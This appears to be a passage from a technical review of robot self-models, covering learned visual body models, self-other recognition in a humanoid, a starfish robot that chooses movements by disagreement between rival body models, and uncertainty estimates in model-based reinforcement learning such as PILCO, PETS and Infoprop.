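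A fixed camera would normally see too little of the arm for this to work. But turning the arm gives the same views as moving the camera around it, so the program treats rotations of the first two joints as camera movements. The designers specified how those two joints rotate, and the network learned how the other two move the arm from the images. The paper's claim that the method uses no kinematic priors, meaning prior knowledge of how the joints move the body, is therefore too strong.

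The arm used the model to trace a spiral in the air and to steer around obstacles whose positions the researchers had supplied. To simulate damage, they replaced one link with a bent one. The camera images then differed visibly from the model's predictions. They retrained the model on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 new images, and its predictions again came closer to the arm's real shape.

Hu, Lin and Lipson measured the model's accuracy in images, which they acknowledge is a compromise. Chen and Tan found that image quality can be misleading. Their two models of a simulated arm with different joint axes produced images of almost equal quality, but one misplaced the hand by 2.5 mm on average and the other by 34 mm. When they switched the background from white to black, the less accurate model scored slightly better on image quality, though neither model's predictions of the hand's position had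 changed.

A model that learns from images also depends on their quality. In *Robust Visual Embodiment*, Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra (2025) added blur, random black and white pixels, or general sensor noise to the images from Hu, Lin and Lipson's arm and to images of a similar arm they had printed themselves. Each kind raised the self-model's error three- to fivefold. A suitable filter for each kind brought the original method's error back down to between 0.0061 and 0.0064, close to its level on clean images. Picking the recorded image with the most similar joint angles, which requires no self-model, gives an error of 0.010, so the model that learned from unfiltered noisy images was probably less accurate than this simpler method.

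Cluttered backgrounds caused a different failure. The original method finds the robot by its colour. Rezvani and colleagues compared the shape it found with the robot's true outline, dividing the area the two shared by the total area they covered, so a perfect match scores 1. The colour filter scored 0.25 in a laboratory and 0.16 in front of colourful leaves. A network trained to recognise the robot scored 0.67 in the laboratory and 0.71 in front of the leaves.

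These remedies clean the images before the self-model learns from them, but they don't lower the precision of the bad ones. The original method weights every image equally, however blurred, so the robot has no estimate of how reliable its images of itself are.

### Finding out which body is its own

A colour filter works only if the designers know what the robot looks like. Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* that earlier visual self-models were designed on the assumption that the robot could already tell which body in view was its own. That assumption isn't safe for a humanoid that works beside people or identical robots. The problem also looks circular, because the robot needs pictures of its own body to fit a self-model but seems to need a self-model to recognise its own body.

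*Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that identifies its own body by comparing its joint readings with each body in view and looking for the one that matches. Infants of three to five months can similarly detect the match between the limb movements they feel and those they see.

The researchers used a Unitree G1, a humanoid 1.32 m tall with 29 joints, and a camera fixed about 2 m in front of it. An existing image program extracted two silhouettes from each frame, one of the robot and one of somebody or something else. The robot's state consisted of its joint angles and the direction it faced. They left out its position in the room because a body's location shouldn't be used to determine whose body it is.

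Nobody labelled the silhouettes. Instead, training relied on timing. One of the two silhouettes in a frame must match the joint readings from that moment, while silhouettes from other moments probably don't. Training runs as follows:

1. One network converts the joint readings into a short list of numbers, and another does the same for each silhouette.
2. A program scores how similar each silhouette's list is to the list for the joint readings.
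3. It blends the two silhouettes' lists, giving much more weight to the more similar one.
4. It compares the joint readings with the blend from the same frame and with the blends from the 31 other frames in the batch. Training adjusts both networks so that the blend from the same frame matches best.

Machine-learning researchers call this contrastive learning. It can succeed only if the blend gives more weight to the robot. A person's outline changes independently of the robot's joints, so it can't help identify which frame the readings came from.

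How sharply the blend favours one silhouette turned out to matter a great deal. The weight of each silhouette is

weight = exp(similarity ÷ τ) ÷ sum of exp(similarity ÷ τ) over both silhouettes

where τ is a temperature that the designers set. Suppose the similarities are 0.80 and 0.79. With τ at 0.003, the first silhouette gets 97% of the weight, and with τ at 0.3 it gets 51%. In the experiment, the lower temperature gave an accuracy of 99.69% and the higher one 68.84%. The 97% is not a calibrated confidence, since a designer could turn it into 51% without changing anything that the robot senses.

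The researchers trained and tested the system on 25,667 real frames with a person in view and on 9,000 simulated frames with a second, identical robot, where appearance can't distinguish the two robots. For comparison, they gave the same scenes and joint angles to four general vision-language models, which take images and text. Guessing would score 50%.

| System | Robot and person (real) | Two identical robots (simulated) |
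|---|---|---|
| Matching with weighted blend | 99.69% | 99.50% |
| Matching with plain average | 75.09% | 95.78% |
| LLaVA v1.6 | 77.02% | 48.78% |
| InstructBLIP | 46.90% | 51.28% |
| GPT-5.5 | 43.05% | 61.67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 62.91% | 59.44% |

Chen, Gao and colleagues describe the vision-language models as performing at or only marginally above chance. That description fits several of the results but not LLaVA's 77% with a person in view. The comparison is also uneven, because the matching system had trained on thousands of frames of this robot, while the general models had not trained on the task. Newer models have since replaced both GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1. Still, the results show that these models couldn't reliably connect a list of joint angles with a visible posture without training to do so.

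The figure for two identical robots also comes from frames that the researchers built by pairing randomly chosen postures, so the robots were rarely in similar positions. Two robots doing the same job in step would be much harder to tell apart, as would a robot and a person copying its every posture.

### From self-recognition to reaching

The silhouettes that the robot picked out as its own then served as training data for an occupancy field. This field also gives a density and a visibility for each point, but it takes as input all 29 joint angles and the robot's position and orientation. The designers gave it no measurements of the body, though they grouped the joints into torso, arms and legs. On 6,013 test images, the predicted silhouettes had an overlap of 0.902 with the true ones, the same score as a field trained on perfectly labelled silhouettes.

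To see how much self-recognition mattered, the researchers deliberately replaced some of the robot's silhouettes with those of the other body.

| Correctly labelled silhouettes | Overlap of the resulting self-model |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.902 |
| 90% | 0.867 |
| 80% | 0.770 |
| 70% | 0.716 |
| 60% | 0.522 |
| 50% | 0.107 |

With a few wrong labels, the model kept the robot's shape but added a faint "ghost" body where the other one stood. With more wrong labels, the boundary between the two bodies broke down. Part of the collapse at 50% is probably due to the scoring method, which counts a point as body only if its value is above 0.5. When half the labels are wrong, values in the robot's own region average about 0.5. But the decline is already clear at 80%, so a robot that often mistakes another body for its own will learn a poor model of itself.

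For reaching, the researchers trained a separate field for the left hand and adjusted the seven joints of the left arm by gradient, as in the table-edge example. A person placed a small night-light on a table, and the robot had to touch it. The researchers counted a reach as successful if the centre of the hand came within 100 mm of the light, because the hand is about 140 mm long and could switch the light on from there. The robot succeeded in 44 of 50 trials, and its closest approach averaged 51 mm, which is accurate enough to press a lamp but not to pick up a pen.

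In a harder task, the arm had to pass through a round hole 200 mm across in a board. The planner used the field for the whole body to reject postures that would hit the board. The hand reached the light in 10 of 14 settings. The robot also copied a person's whole-body postures with an average error of 36 mm, but it needed outside support to stay upright because the model contains only geometry, not weight or balance.

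### Whose body does the model describe?

Nothing in the fitting procedure is specific to the robot that runs it. The roboticist Josh Bongard told Rao that a robot able to model itself easily could also model other robots, autonomous cars or "someone reaching for your off switch". Rezvani and colleagues came close to this when they fitted a model of the Columbia arm to published data, on a workstation not connected to the arm. Their model isn't a self-model, because the arm it describes doesn't have it.

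A body model is a self-model when its joint readings come from the body it describes and the commands that a planner finds with it move that same body. A copy of the model on a second arm of the same type would become that arm's self-model once that arm's encoders supplied its joint readings and that arm's motors followed the plans made with it. The copy would probably be slightly wrong at first, because no two arms are exactly alike, but the second arm could correct it by babbling.

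In the humanoid study, Chen, Gao and colleagues use a simpler criterion, defining the self as the visible body whose configuration changes in agreement with the robot's internal state. If an experimenter secretly fed the robot the joint readings of the robot beside it, the system would pick out its neighbour and learn a model of the neighbour's body. The neighbour would then be the self by this definition. But when the robot tried to reach for a lamp, its own arm would move while the readings stayed the same, which would expose the mistake.

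The matching system couldn't detect this by itself, because it compares measured joint angles with a still silhouette and never compares commands with results. Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless describe it as identifying the body that moves in response to the robot's commands. The resulting model meets the content test for the body, since it describes the robot's own shape and guides the robot's own arm. To meet the test for the robot's actions, it would also have to predict what a command will do, including when a motor fails to carry it out.

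Columbia Engineering reports that Lipson calls self-modelling a primitive form of self-awareness, though he says the kind his group has shown is "trivial compared to that of humans". The experiments support the narrower claim that a robot can learn the shape of its body and use that knowledge to plan, but they don't test whether the robot is aware of anything.

### Occupancy is not confidence in the model

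Most of these self-models have no uncertainty to which the content test could apply. Their outputs can look like probabilities, but they don't measure how reliable the model is.

An occupancy field might give a probability of 0.5 that a point lies inside the forearm because the forearm's edge runs through that point, or because the training images were blurred there. This probability is a prediction about the body, and it can be badly wrong. In a posture unlike any in its training data, the same field might give 0.99 for a point that the arm never touches.

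Confidence in the model is a separate quantity, which an ensemble can estimate. If ten networks all output 0.5 for a point, the point is a borderline case in every model. If five output 0 and five output 1, the average is still 0.5, but their predictions about the body conflict. A single field would output 0.5 in both cases. The total variance is also 0.25 in both, but by the law of total variance it is all aleatoric in the first case and all epistemic in the second.

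The mislabelled silhouettes show how this can go wrong. Training minimises squared error, so the best prediction for each pixel is the average of its labels. If a fifth of the silhouettes belong to a person who usually stands in one spot, the model will predict about 0.2 there. That looks like a 20% chance that the robot's body is there, when the true chance is zero. The labelling error cannot be detected from the output alone.

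The mismatch that reveals damage is closer to a measure of reliability, since it is the model's actual error. But the robot can measure it only after moving, so it could not have helped the planner avoid the three paths that ended in a collision. It also differs from a probability distribution over possible bodies, which some robots use to decide how to adapt. Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that a network they trained from scratch to locate the hand made larger errors on targets further from its training data. A robot could measure that distance before moving, as a possible warning of error, but theirs did not use it.

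*Stochastic Implicit Neural Signed Distance Functions for Safe Motion Planning* (2023) is a partial exception. Its network takes the robot's posture and a noisy sensor reading of a point, and returns an average distance and a standard deviation for each link. This uncertainty concerns the space around the robot's body, but it covers noise in the sensor, not gaps in what the network has learned. Lanillos and Cheng's robot arm is another partial exception. It combines several senses to estimate its posture, and it also assumes a certain amount of noise in each sense.

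Without such estimates, a planner can make systematic errors, because it searches for joint angles that look good in the model, and some look good only because the model is wrong there. Chen and Tan observed a related problem when they compared two models of a simulated four-legged robot. The model whose solutions came closer to the foot targets by its own predictions missed the actual targets by nearly ten times as much as the other. *Toward Uncertainty-Aware, Physics-Grounded Human World Models* (2026) warns that a planner will exploit any error the model doesn't flag. It proposes giving robots estimates of both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty about the body of a person working next to them, rather than about their own bodies, and its method produces both estimates in 11.6 milliseconds.

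## Choosing movements that settle between rival body models

A robot that keeps several models of its body can check where their predictions differ. In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson of Cornell University described a robot that did this with 15 self-models. It used where the models disagreed to decide how to move next, both while it was learning its body and after the researchers removed part of a leg.

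The robot looked like a starfish, with a flat body, four two-part legs and eight motorised joints. It started with no information about how its parts fitted together. Weiss, in Science News, put the number of possible arrangements at about 100,000. The robot's only evidence about its shape was how far its main body tilted, left or right and forward or back, after each movement. Its joint sensors only confirmed that the motors had reached the commanded angles.

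Earlier robots had recovered from damage by trial and error, which took hundreds or thousands of physical tests. Bongard told Scientific American that a planetary rover can't risk that many, because it might damage itself further or fall off a cliff. So the aim was to learn as much as possible from each movement.

### Fifteen candidates, sixteen movements

The method came from Bongard and Lipson (2005), in *Nonlinear System Identification Using Coevolution of Models and Tests*, where one population of candidate models evolves alongside a population of tests. On the robot it ran as follows:

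1. The robot makes a movement, chosen at random the first time, and records the tilt of its body.
2. A program adjusts 15 candidate self-models so that each reproduces all the tilts recorded so far as closely as it can.
3. The program simulates possible new movements on every candidate and picks the one for which their predicted tilts differ most.
4. The robot makes that movement, and the program returns to step 2.
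5. After 16 cycles, the program takes the most accurate candidate and searches in simulation for a way of walking forward, which the robot then carries out.

Bongard (2009), in *Accelerating Self-Modeling in Cooperative Robot Teams*, gives more detail for a robot of the same kind. The program copies a candidate, makes a small random change and keeps the copy only if it fits the recorded tilts better. It repeats this 200 times per cycle for each candidate. The program is given information including the number, shape and mass of the parts and which way each motor turns. It must infer which part attaches to which, and where.

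The candidates were explicit physical simulations. The 2006 team gave two reasons for not using neural networks: people can check a simulated body by looking at it, and a network trained only to predict tilt could not have predicted how far a gait would carry the robot.

It is less clear how independently the robot sensed its own tilt. The robot carried two tilt sensors, but Koos, Cully and Mouret (2013) report in *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm* that an external camera recorded the tilt. In the 2009 work, someone measured the tilt by hand to a tenth of a degree. Koos and colleagues warn that noisier readings from on-board sensors could make the body much harder to identify.

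### Which movement is worth making?

Suppose the robot knows how its parts connect but not the length of one leg, which could be 6, 10 or 14 cm. It has two possible test movements. In movement A, it raises all four legs, so its body rests flat on the floor. In movement B, it pushes down with the leg of unknown length, which tips the body up on that side.

| Candidate leg length | Predicted tilt, movement A | Predicted tilt, movement B |
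|---|---|---|
| 6 cm | 0° | 8° |
| 10 cm | 0° | 14° |
| 14 cm | 0° | 20° |
| Variance of the predictions | 0 | 24 |

All the candidates predict the same result for movement A, so it can't separate them. If the robot makes movement B and tilts by 13°, the three candidates are wrong by 5°, 1° and 7°, so the 10 cm leg fits best. The program might replace the other two candidates with legs of 9 and 11 cm. The predictions for movement B would then be 12.5°, 14° and 15.5°, and their variance would fall from 24 to 1.5.

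Each candidate predicts a single tilt with no spread of its own, so all the variance in this small ensemble is epistemic.

### Comparison with random movement

To test whether choosing movements helped, the team ran two other versions of the program. One made 16 random movements and then fitted its models to all the results at once. The other refitted its models after every movement, as the full method did, but moved at random. Each version had 30 runs before the damage and 30 after. All used about the same amount of computation, roughly 250,000 internal simulations per run before the damage and slightly more afterwards.

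| | Random movements, one fit at the end | Random movements, refitted each time | Movements chosen by disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that found the correct structure | 7 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| Mean model error before damage | 9.62 cm | 9.70 cm | 7.31 cm |
| Mean error in the damaged leg's length | 5.60 cm | 4.55 cm | 2.17 cm |

Refitting after each movement made little difference before the damage, so the gain came from choosing the movements. The counts of correct structures are weak evidence by themselves, since a gap of 13 to 8 in 30 runs could easily be chance. The errors are stronger evidence. Before the damage, the standard deviation was below 1.5 cm in every version, so a gap of more than 2 cm is very unlikely to be chance.

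For the damage trial, the researchers removed the lower part of one leg, leaving 9.7 cm. All three versions restarted from the best model that the full method had produced. Choosing movements by disagreement cut the average error by at least half and made the results more consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.55 cm against about 3 cm for the other two. The robot then found a new gait and limped forward.

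This diagnosis was easier than the original problem. After the damage, the program kept the structure it had already found and changed only the sizes of the limbs, so it could not have represented a bent leg.

The team also tested how well the undamaged robot's model predicted walking. They searched for a gait 30 times and had the robot perform each result, along with 30 random behaviours for comparison. The planned gaits tended to move the robot forward and the random behaviours did not, although the distances differed from the predictions. The researchers attributed the differences mostly to friction and to symmetrical postures, from which a robot can tip either way.

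### Disagreement and true error

The full method still ended with the wrong structure in 17 of 30 runs. Koos and colleagues consider this a serious weakness, and note that an earlier simulated experiment needed 600 to 1,500 tests to identify the body consistently. Could a robot on another planet, with only one run and no researcher to check the result, tell whether that run had gone well?

The robot can't measure its model's true error, because that would take an accurate description of its body, and if it had one it wouldn't need the model. In the 2009 work, Bongard separates two kinds of error. "Subjective" error is the average gap between the recorded tilts and those a candidate model predicts, which the program can calculate. "Objective" error is the average distance between where the candidate places the body parts and where they really are, which only someone with access to the real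 robot can calculate. A candidate with a leg in the wrong place may still reproduce the few tilts recorded so far.

The program can also calculate disagreement, since this requires only the candidates' predictions. In 2006 the team compared the final disagreement in each of the 30 runs with the true error and found that the two were positively correlated (Spearman rank correlation 0.425, P below 0.02). This is the most important result here because it connects disagreement to the true error, which the robot can't calculate.

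The correlation between disagreement and error is modest. If the two roughly follow a joint normal distribution, the run with more disagreement will have the larger error in about 65% of random pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. With only 30 runs, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7. Disagreement can help rank runs or suggest that a robot should keep testing, but it doesn't give the robot an error bar in centimetres.

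The researchers, rather than the robot, ranked the 30 completed runs by how closely each run's candidate body models agreed. They used the best model from the run with the most agreement for walking and for the damage trial. The robot made 16 movements in every run, however much its candidate models still disagreed at the end.

The robot partly passes the calibration test. The disagreement between its body models carries information about real error. But the test requires uncertainty to be higher for movements that the model predicts badly, and the correlation doesn't show this because it has only one value of disagreement per run.

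### When the candidates agree and are wrong

Suppose the leg in the example is really 10 cm long, but the floor slopes so that every tilt reading is 6° too high. Movement B now gives 20° instead of 14°, so the 14 cm candidate fits perfectly. The program replaces the others with lengths close to 14 cm. The candidates now almost agree, but they are all about 4 cm too long.

Movement A would have exposed the mistake, because the body would have tilted by 6° when every candidate predicted 0°. But the program ranks movements by how much the candidates disagree, so it gives movement A a score of zero and has no way to search for an error that all the candidates share.

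The 2009 version partly deals with this by adding two numbers to each self-model, a sideways bias and a forward bias, so the candidates can differ on the slope as well as the body. However, the same bias could come from sloping ground, a faulty sensor or a worn motor, and the program doesn't distinguish between them. This matters for the content test because only the slope is external to the robot.

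The fitting procedure can also make candidates agree without any new evidence, and agreement produced this way does little to show that they are right. Bongard (2007), in *Action-selection and crossover strategies for self-modeling machines*, tried crossover, which mixes parts of one candidate into another. Crossover reduced the candidates' average error but made informative new movements harder to find. According to the 2009 paper, crossover makes the candidates more alike, so there are fewer disagreements to exploit.

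A limited form of sharing worked better. In 2009, Bongard used one physical robot to stand in for several, each with its own bias. The robots exchanged their better self-models, and parts could pass only from weaker candidates to stronger ones. After ten cycles, two robots sharing models had found the correct structure in four of their first six trials, while a robot working alone had found it in none of its first six.

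### The most disputed movement is not always the best

Bongard's 2007 paper also reports that, contrary to what theory predicts, the best new test on the robot was not the one on which the current models disagreed most.

The 2009 paper describes a kind of movement that can lead the program to discard a good candidate model. If the robot balances on its left and right upper legs, its body may stay level while an almost perfect self-model predicts that it will tip over. A tiny error in the model may then produce a large error in its prediction.

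Suppose a third movement, C, balances the robot in this way. The three candidate models predict tilts of −15°, 0° and 15°, a variance of 150, compared with 24 for B. But the real body may tip either way because the floor is slightly uneven, which gives C's result a variance of, say, 225. If B's result has a variance of 1, dividing disagreement by noise gives 24 for B and about 0.67 for C, so B is clearly the better test.

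The inverse of that noise is the precision of the movement's result. Bongard's program assesses this precision indirectly, by making a slightly altered copy of each candidate body model and simulating the movement on both. If the two predictions differ widely, the movement gets a penalty. The program thus estimates, before the robot moves, whether the result would be an unreliable guide to the robot's body. This is closer to the anticipation test than disagreement between candidates alone, but the estimate only affects which movement the robot makes. The program gives all results equal weight once it has them.

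### Seth's reading: an experiment on oneself

In active inference, the simplest reason to act is to make a prediction come true. In *The Cybernetic Bayesian Brain*, Seth uses the 2006 robot to argue that an agent may also act to challenge its predictions or to decide between rival ones. The robot chooses movements that test hypotheses about its body, much as a scientist chooses an experiment on which two theories disagree.

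Seth finds a human parallel in the rubber-hand illusion. The illusion collapses if a person moves a finger and the rubber hand stays still, but it gets stronger if a virtual hand copies the movement, presumably because the idea that the hand is one's own has passed a harder test.

Seth calls the robot's procedure "much like active inference" but acknowledges important differences from Bayesian inference. The treatment of precision is an especially relevant difference. In Seth's account, an agent weights its prediction errors by their precision and, when it considers an action, also predicts how that precision would change. The robot predicts the tilt that would follow from movements it hasn't made, but it treats all tilt errors as equally reliable when ranking its candidates.

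Seth also argues that a good self-model needs to predict what the robot will sense across a range of actions, more than it needs to match the physical body. That is true for control in familiar situations, but matching the body matters once the robot uses its model for something it hasn't tested. This robot had data only on tilt, and it used its model to predict how far it would walk. A model with the wrong structure could reproduce every recorded tilt and still lead to a useless gait.

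### Metzinger's reading: a self-model with no conscious self

Metzinger credits this robot with an unconscious self-model, and takes it as proof that a system need not be alive to have one. The robot revised its body model after losing part of a leg, whereas people with phantom limbs may go on feeling an arm they have lost. Metzinger sees control of the whole body through a single model as the first step towards becoming an autonomous agent, and adds that "awareness obviously is a second step".

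Later in the same paper, Metzinger writes that a conscious self emerges when the system can no longer recognise its self-model as a model "on the level of conscious experience". The robot's models are unconscious, so he would not call them opaque, even though the robot might seem to recognise them as models when it compares 15 of them and rejects the poor ones.

Metzinger's reading also fits the walking stage better than the testing stage. He looks for a coherent model that a system uses to control its body, and the robot has one only when it walks. During testing, it has 15 incompatible models of its body and has not yet selected one. This is also the only stage at which it has any measure of uncertainty about itself. Once the program selects a model, the gait depends on that model alone, which has no variance.

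### Is disagreement already a form of precision?

If an engineer altered only the disagreement scores, the robot would make different test movements, so in that narrow sense it passes the control test.

A score for choosing experiments serves a different purpose from a precision. High disagreement makes a movement attractive when the robot is learning, because the result will be informative, but should make it less attractive when the robot is walking, because the prediction may be wrong. The 2006 robot used disagreement only for learning.

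Suppose three candidate body models remain. The best-fitting one predicts 30 cm of forward movement for one gait and 20 cm for another. The other two predict 5 and 10 cm for the first gait, and 21 and 22 cm for the second. The robot would choose the first gait because it uses only the best-fitting model. A planner that penalized gaits on which the models disagree would choose the second.

If the robot uses disagreement between its body models only to choose experiments, that disagreement is therefore not yet self-precision under the working definition. It helps the robot get better evidence about its body, but it doesn't determine how much that evidence counts or how far the robot relies on the model afterwards. The robot already had the numbers needed to determine both, but its program didn't use them that way.

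Koos and colleagues built a six-legged robot that let the expected error of its self-model affect how it walked. They criticised the 2006 method for spending effort on parts of the body that might not matter for the task. After damage, their robot kept its self-model, a hand-designed simulation of its intact body, unchanged and learned where that simulation could no longer be trusted.

The program searched for gaits in the simulation. It picked a gait at random from its current set 25 times, and the real robot tried each one for three seconds. An on-board camera estimated how far the robot had moved, and the program recorded the error between that distance and the simulated one. It used these errors to learn to predict the error for untried gaits, based on when each simulated leg touched the ground. It then favoured gaits with a long simulated distance and a small predicted error. If a leg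 was broken, gaits that relied on it would have large errors, so the search moved away from them without identifying the broken leg.

The whole process took about 20 minutes. In trials with missing legs, broken legs and failed motors, it consistently gave substantially better results than the other methods tested, including the 2006 one. Its estimate of reliability comes from measured errors and applies to particular gaits, which is closer to what the calibration and control tests require. This estimate affects only the choice of gait, though, because no reading, however reliable, can change this robot's model of its body.

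## Estimating uncertainty in reinforcement-learning agents' models of movement

Koos and colleagues' six-legged robot learned how reliable its simulation was for each three-second gait as a whole. An agent with a learned forward model can estimate reliability at each time step of a movement, because the model can output a variance with each predicted state.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style introduction, points out that a policy trained inside a model can exploit the model's errors, much as a planner can. Researchers call this model exploitation.

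### Gaussian processes

Marc Deisenroth and Carl Rasmussen introduced an early solution, PILCO, in 2011. Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen (2015), in *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control*, describe it in full. Its forward model is a Gaussian process, which keeps a probability distribution over the many smooth functions that could have produced the recorded data. These functions nearly coincide close to a recorded movement and spread apart farther away. With one recorded movement, the variance of the prediction for a new one is

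epistemic variance = s − k² ÷ (s + n), with k = s × exp(−d² ÷ 2ℓ²)

Here s is the variance before any data, n is the noise variance, d is the distance between the two movements, and ℓ is the distance over which the model expects results to stay similar. If s is 16, n is 1 and ℓ is 10 degrees, the variance is 0.9 for a repeat of the recorded movement, 10.5 for a movement that starts 10 degrees away, and almost exactly 16 for one that starts 30 degrees away.

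The result of the recorded movement doesn't appear in the formula. Once the program has set s, n and ℓ, the variance depends only on where the data lie, not on how accurate the predictions there are. *PIPPS* (2019), which builds on PILCO, adds that the learned noise term need not match the real noise in the sensors.

PILCO learns in a loop:

1. The robot applies random commands and records what happens.
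2. A program fits the Gaussian process to the recordings.
3. It predicts a chain of future states under the current policy and carries the variance forward from each state to the next.
4. It adjusts the policy to reduce the expected cost, which depends on the distance from the goal.
5. The robot tries the new policy, and the program returns to step 2 with the extra data.

In one simulated task, a cart had to swing a hanging pole upright and balance it. PILCO succeeded in 94.52% of cases, but never when the researchers kept the Gaussian process's average prediction and discarded its model uncertainty. Random commands rarely bring the pole near the top, so the model has to extrapolate there, and a model that gives only a single best guess makes arbitrary predictions with full confidence. This comparison comes close to the intervention the control test requires, because it removes the model's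 variance but keeps its average prediction.

A real cart learned the task from 17.5 seconds of experience. A $370 arm with no joint sensors learned to stack a tower of foam blocks from 230 seconds. But the computation required rises steeply with the amount of data, and smooth functions model a foot hitting the ground poorly.

### Ensembles of networks

Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, replaced the Gaussian process with five neural networks. Their method, PETS, was designed for larger bodies and abrupt contacts. Each network predicts both a next state and a noise variance. For a single reading, training minimises

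precision × squared error − ln precision

This is twice the free-energy term that Baioumy and colleagues' arm used for each sensor, so each network learns its noise variance the way an active inference agent can learn a sensor's precision.

A single network can't represent epistemic uncertainty, and Chua and colleagues warn that the variance it predicts takes arbitrary values far from the training data. They therefore trained several networks, each on its own random resample of the recordings, so that the predictions would differ most where data are scarce. By the law of total variance, the total predictive variance is the average noise variance that the networks predict plus the variance of their mean predictions.

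For example, five networks might predict that a command will leave an elbow at 30, 31, 29, 30 and 40 degrees, each with a noise variance of 1:

mean = (30 + 31 + 29 + 30 + 40) ÷ 5 = 32

epistemic part = (2² + 1² + 3² + 2² + 8²) ÷ 5 = 16.4

total variance = 1 + 16.4 = 17.4

Almost all the uncertainty is epistemic, so trying the movement would be informative. But the fifth network accounts for 64 of the 82 squared degrees in the sum. Without it, the mean would be 30 degrees and the epistemic part 0.5 squared degrees. No network predicts the actual mean of 32 degrees. With only five networks, one can strongly affect the estimate, and the variance can't be used to tell whether that network is the one that is wrong.

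### Planning with several possible futures

PETS plans by following many imagined copies of the robot, called particles:

1. The planner proposes a sequence of commands.
2. It places 20 particles at the robot's present state and assigns each to one of the five networks.
3. Each particle moves to a next state drawn from its network's prediction, and repeats this to the end of the sequence.
4. The planner averages the reward over all the particles.
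5. After comparing many sequences, the robot carries out only the first command of the best one, observes the result and plans again.

In the elbow example, four particles would follow each network. If the elbow had a hard stop at 35 degrees, the four that follow the fifth network would hit it. With a reward of 1 for a safe arrival and −10 for a collision, the average reward would be (16 × 1 − 4 × 10) ÷ 20 = −1.2. The planner would prefer a slower movement with a reward of 0.6 if all five networks predicted that it was safe. A planner that used the mean prediction of 32 degrees would expect no collision.

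The estimated uncertainty also depends on whether each particle keeps the same network from step to step. If disagreement between networks adds a typical error of 1 degree per step, the errors can total 25 degrees after 25 steps when each particle keeps its network. When particles switch networks at random at every step, the errors partly cancel and typically total 5 degrees. Chua and colleagues tried both versions. PILCO treats model uncertainty as fresh noise at every step, which can make it underestimate the accumulated uncertainty, as Deisenroth and colleagues acknowledge.

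On the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, PETS needed 8 times fewer samples than Soft Actor-Critic and 125 times fewer than Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Those two methods are model-free, meaning they learn a policy from rewards without predicting the next state. Ensembles of networks that also predicted noise did best in all but the simplest of four tasks, and a single network that didn't estimate uncertainty did worst. The choice of model made more difference than how the planner carried uncertainty forward.

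### Exploring where the models disagree

The 2006 starfish robot chose movements on which its candidate body models disagreed. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes Plan2Explore, which applies the same idea to deep networks by rewarding the agent for reaching states where the models in its ensemble disagree. The agent learns a model without any particular task, and can then adapt quickly when it is given one.

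An agent that explores this way has to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. For example, a second movement might have a noise variance of 20, because of a slipping gear, and an epistemic variance of 0.5. Its total of 20.5 exceeds the elbow's 17.4, so an agent that seeks total variance will keep testing the gear and learn almost nothing. Chua and colleagues warn of this but leave exploration to later work. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes PEARL, an agent built on PETS for cutting emissions, which begins by seeking states with the highest predictive variance. If that variance includes noise, the warning applies to PEARL too.

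PILCO explores without a separate exploration bonus, because it seeks or avoids uncertainty depending on how well it expects to do. Its penalty for distance from the goal levels off far away. When the predicted outcomes are bad, a wider spread therefore adds some good ones without making the bad ones much worse, so the agent seeks uncertainty. Near the goal, a wider spread mostly adds bad outcomes, so the agent avoids uncertainty.

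### Penalties, stopping rules and cheaper estimates

A more direct way to prevent model exploitation is to subtract the uncertainty from the reward. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, did this for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. Their ensemble has five output heads on one shared network, and the policy practises inside it with

adjusted reward = predicted reward − λ × disagreement

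The designers choose λ, which sets how much disagreement lowers a step's score. One imagined step might have a reward of 1.0 and a disagreement of 0.4, while a safer one has a reward of 0.8 and a disagreement of 0.05. The riskier step scores higher when λ is 0.2 (0.92 against 0.79), but the safer step scores higher when λ is 1 (0.75 against 0.6).

When the weight on uncertainty was 0.5 or lower, the policies earned high rewards in imagination but collided or failed to walk when the researchers tested them on the real dynamics. Model exploitation usually shows up this way, with imagined reward rising while real reward doesn't. A weight of 1 worked, but at 2 and above the robot often just stood still. The agent therefore depends on its designers to decide how much its uncertainty should count.

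Li and colleagues also trained a walking policy on about an hour of recordings from the real robot, without a physics simulator. But those recordings came from a policy that could already walk.

An agent can end an imagined run when its model becomes unreliable, instead of penalising uncertain steps. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, describe a method called Infoprop, which ends a run when the networks disagree too much at one step or when small losses of information have added up. Infoprop is also designed to remove disagreement from the predictions. It first averages the networks' predictions, weighting each by its precision. In the elbow example all five have the same precision, so the result is still 32 degrees, with a noise variance of 1.

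If a draw from the ensemble then comes out at 40 degrees, Infoprop estimates how much of the 8-degree difference reflects real noise in the elbow:

1 ÷ (1 + 16.4) = 0.057, so the corrected angle is 32 + 0.057 × 8 = 32.5 degrees

Infoprop attributes the rest to what the networks have not learned. Of these methods, it is the closest to precision in active inference, because the agent's uncertainty about its own movement changes what it predicts as well as which action it prefers. The correction assumes that the networks are right on average, so Infoprop uses it only where their predictions differ little. It would probably have stopped before a step this uncertain.

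Subhasish, Hose and Trimpe (2026), in *Learning to Race in Minutes*, used Infoprop on the Mini Wheelbot, a small robot that balances like a unicycle. Training began with a minute of driving by joystick. The robot completed its first lap after six minutes of real experience and reached its best performance after 11. It averaged 0.5 metres per second, compared with 0.15 for the controller used in the joystick driving, and learned to slip through fast corners. This was a single training run, and the researchers didn't repeat it with the uncertainty removed, so it is unclear how much the uncertainty contributed to the system's fast learning.

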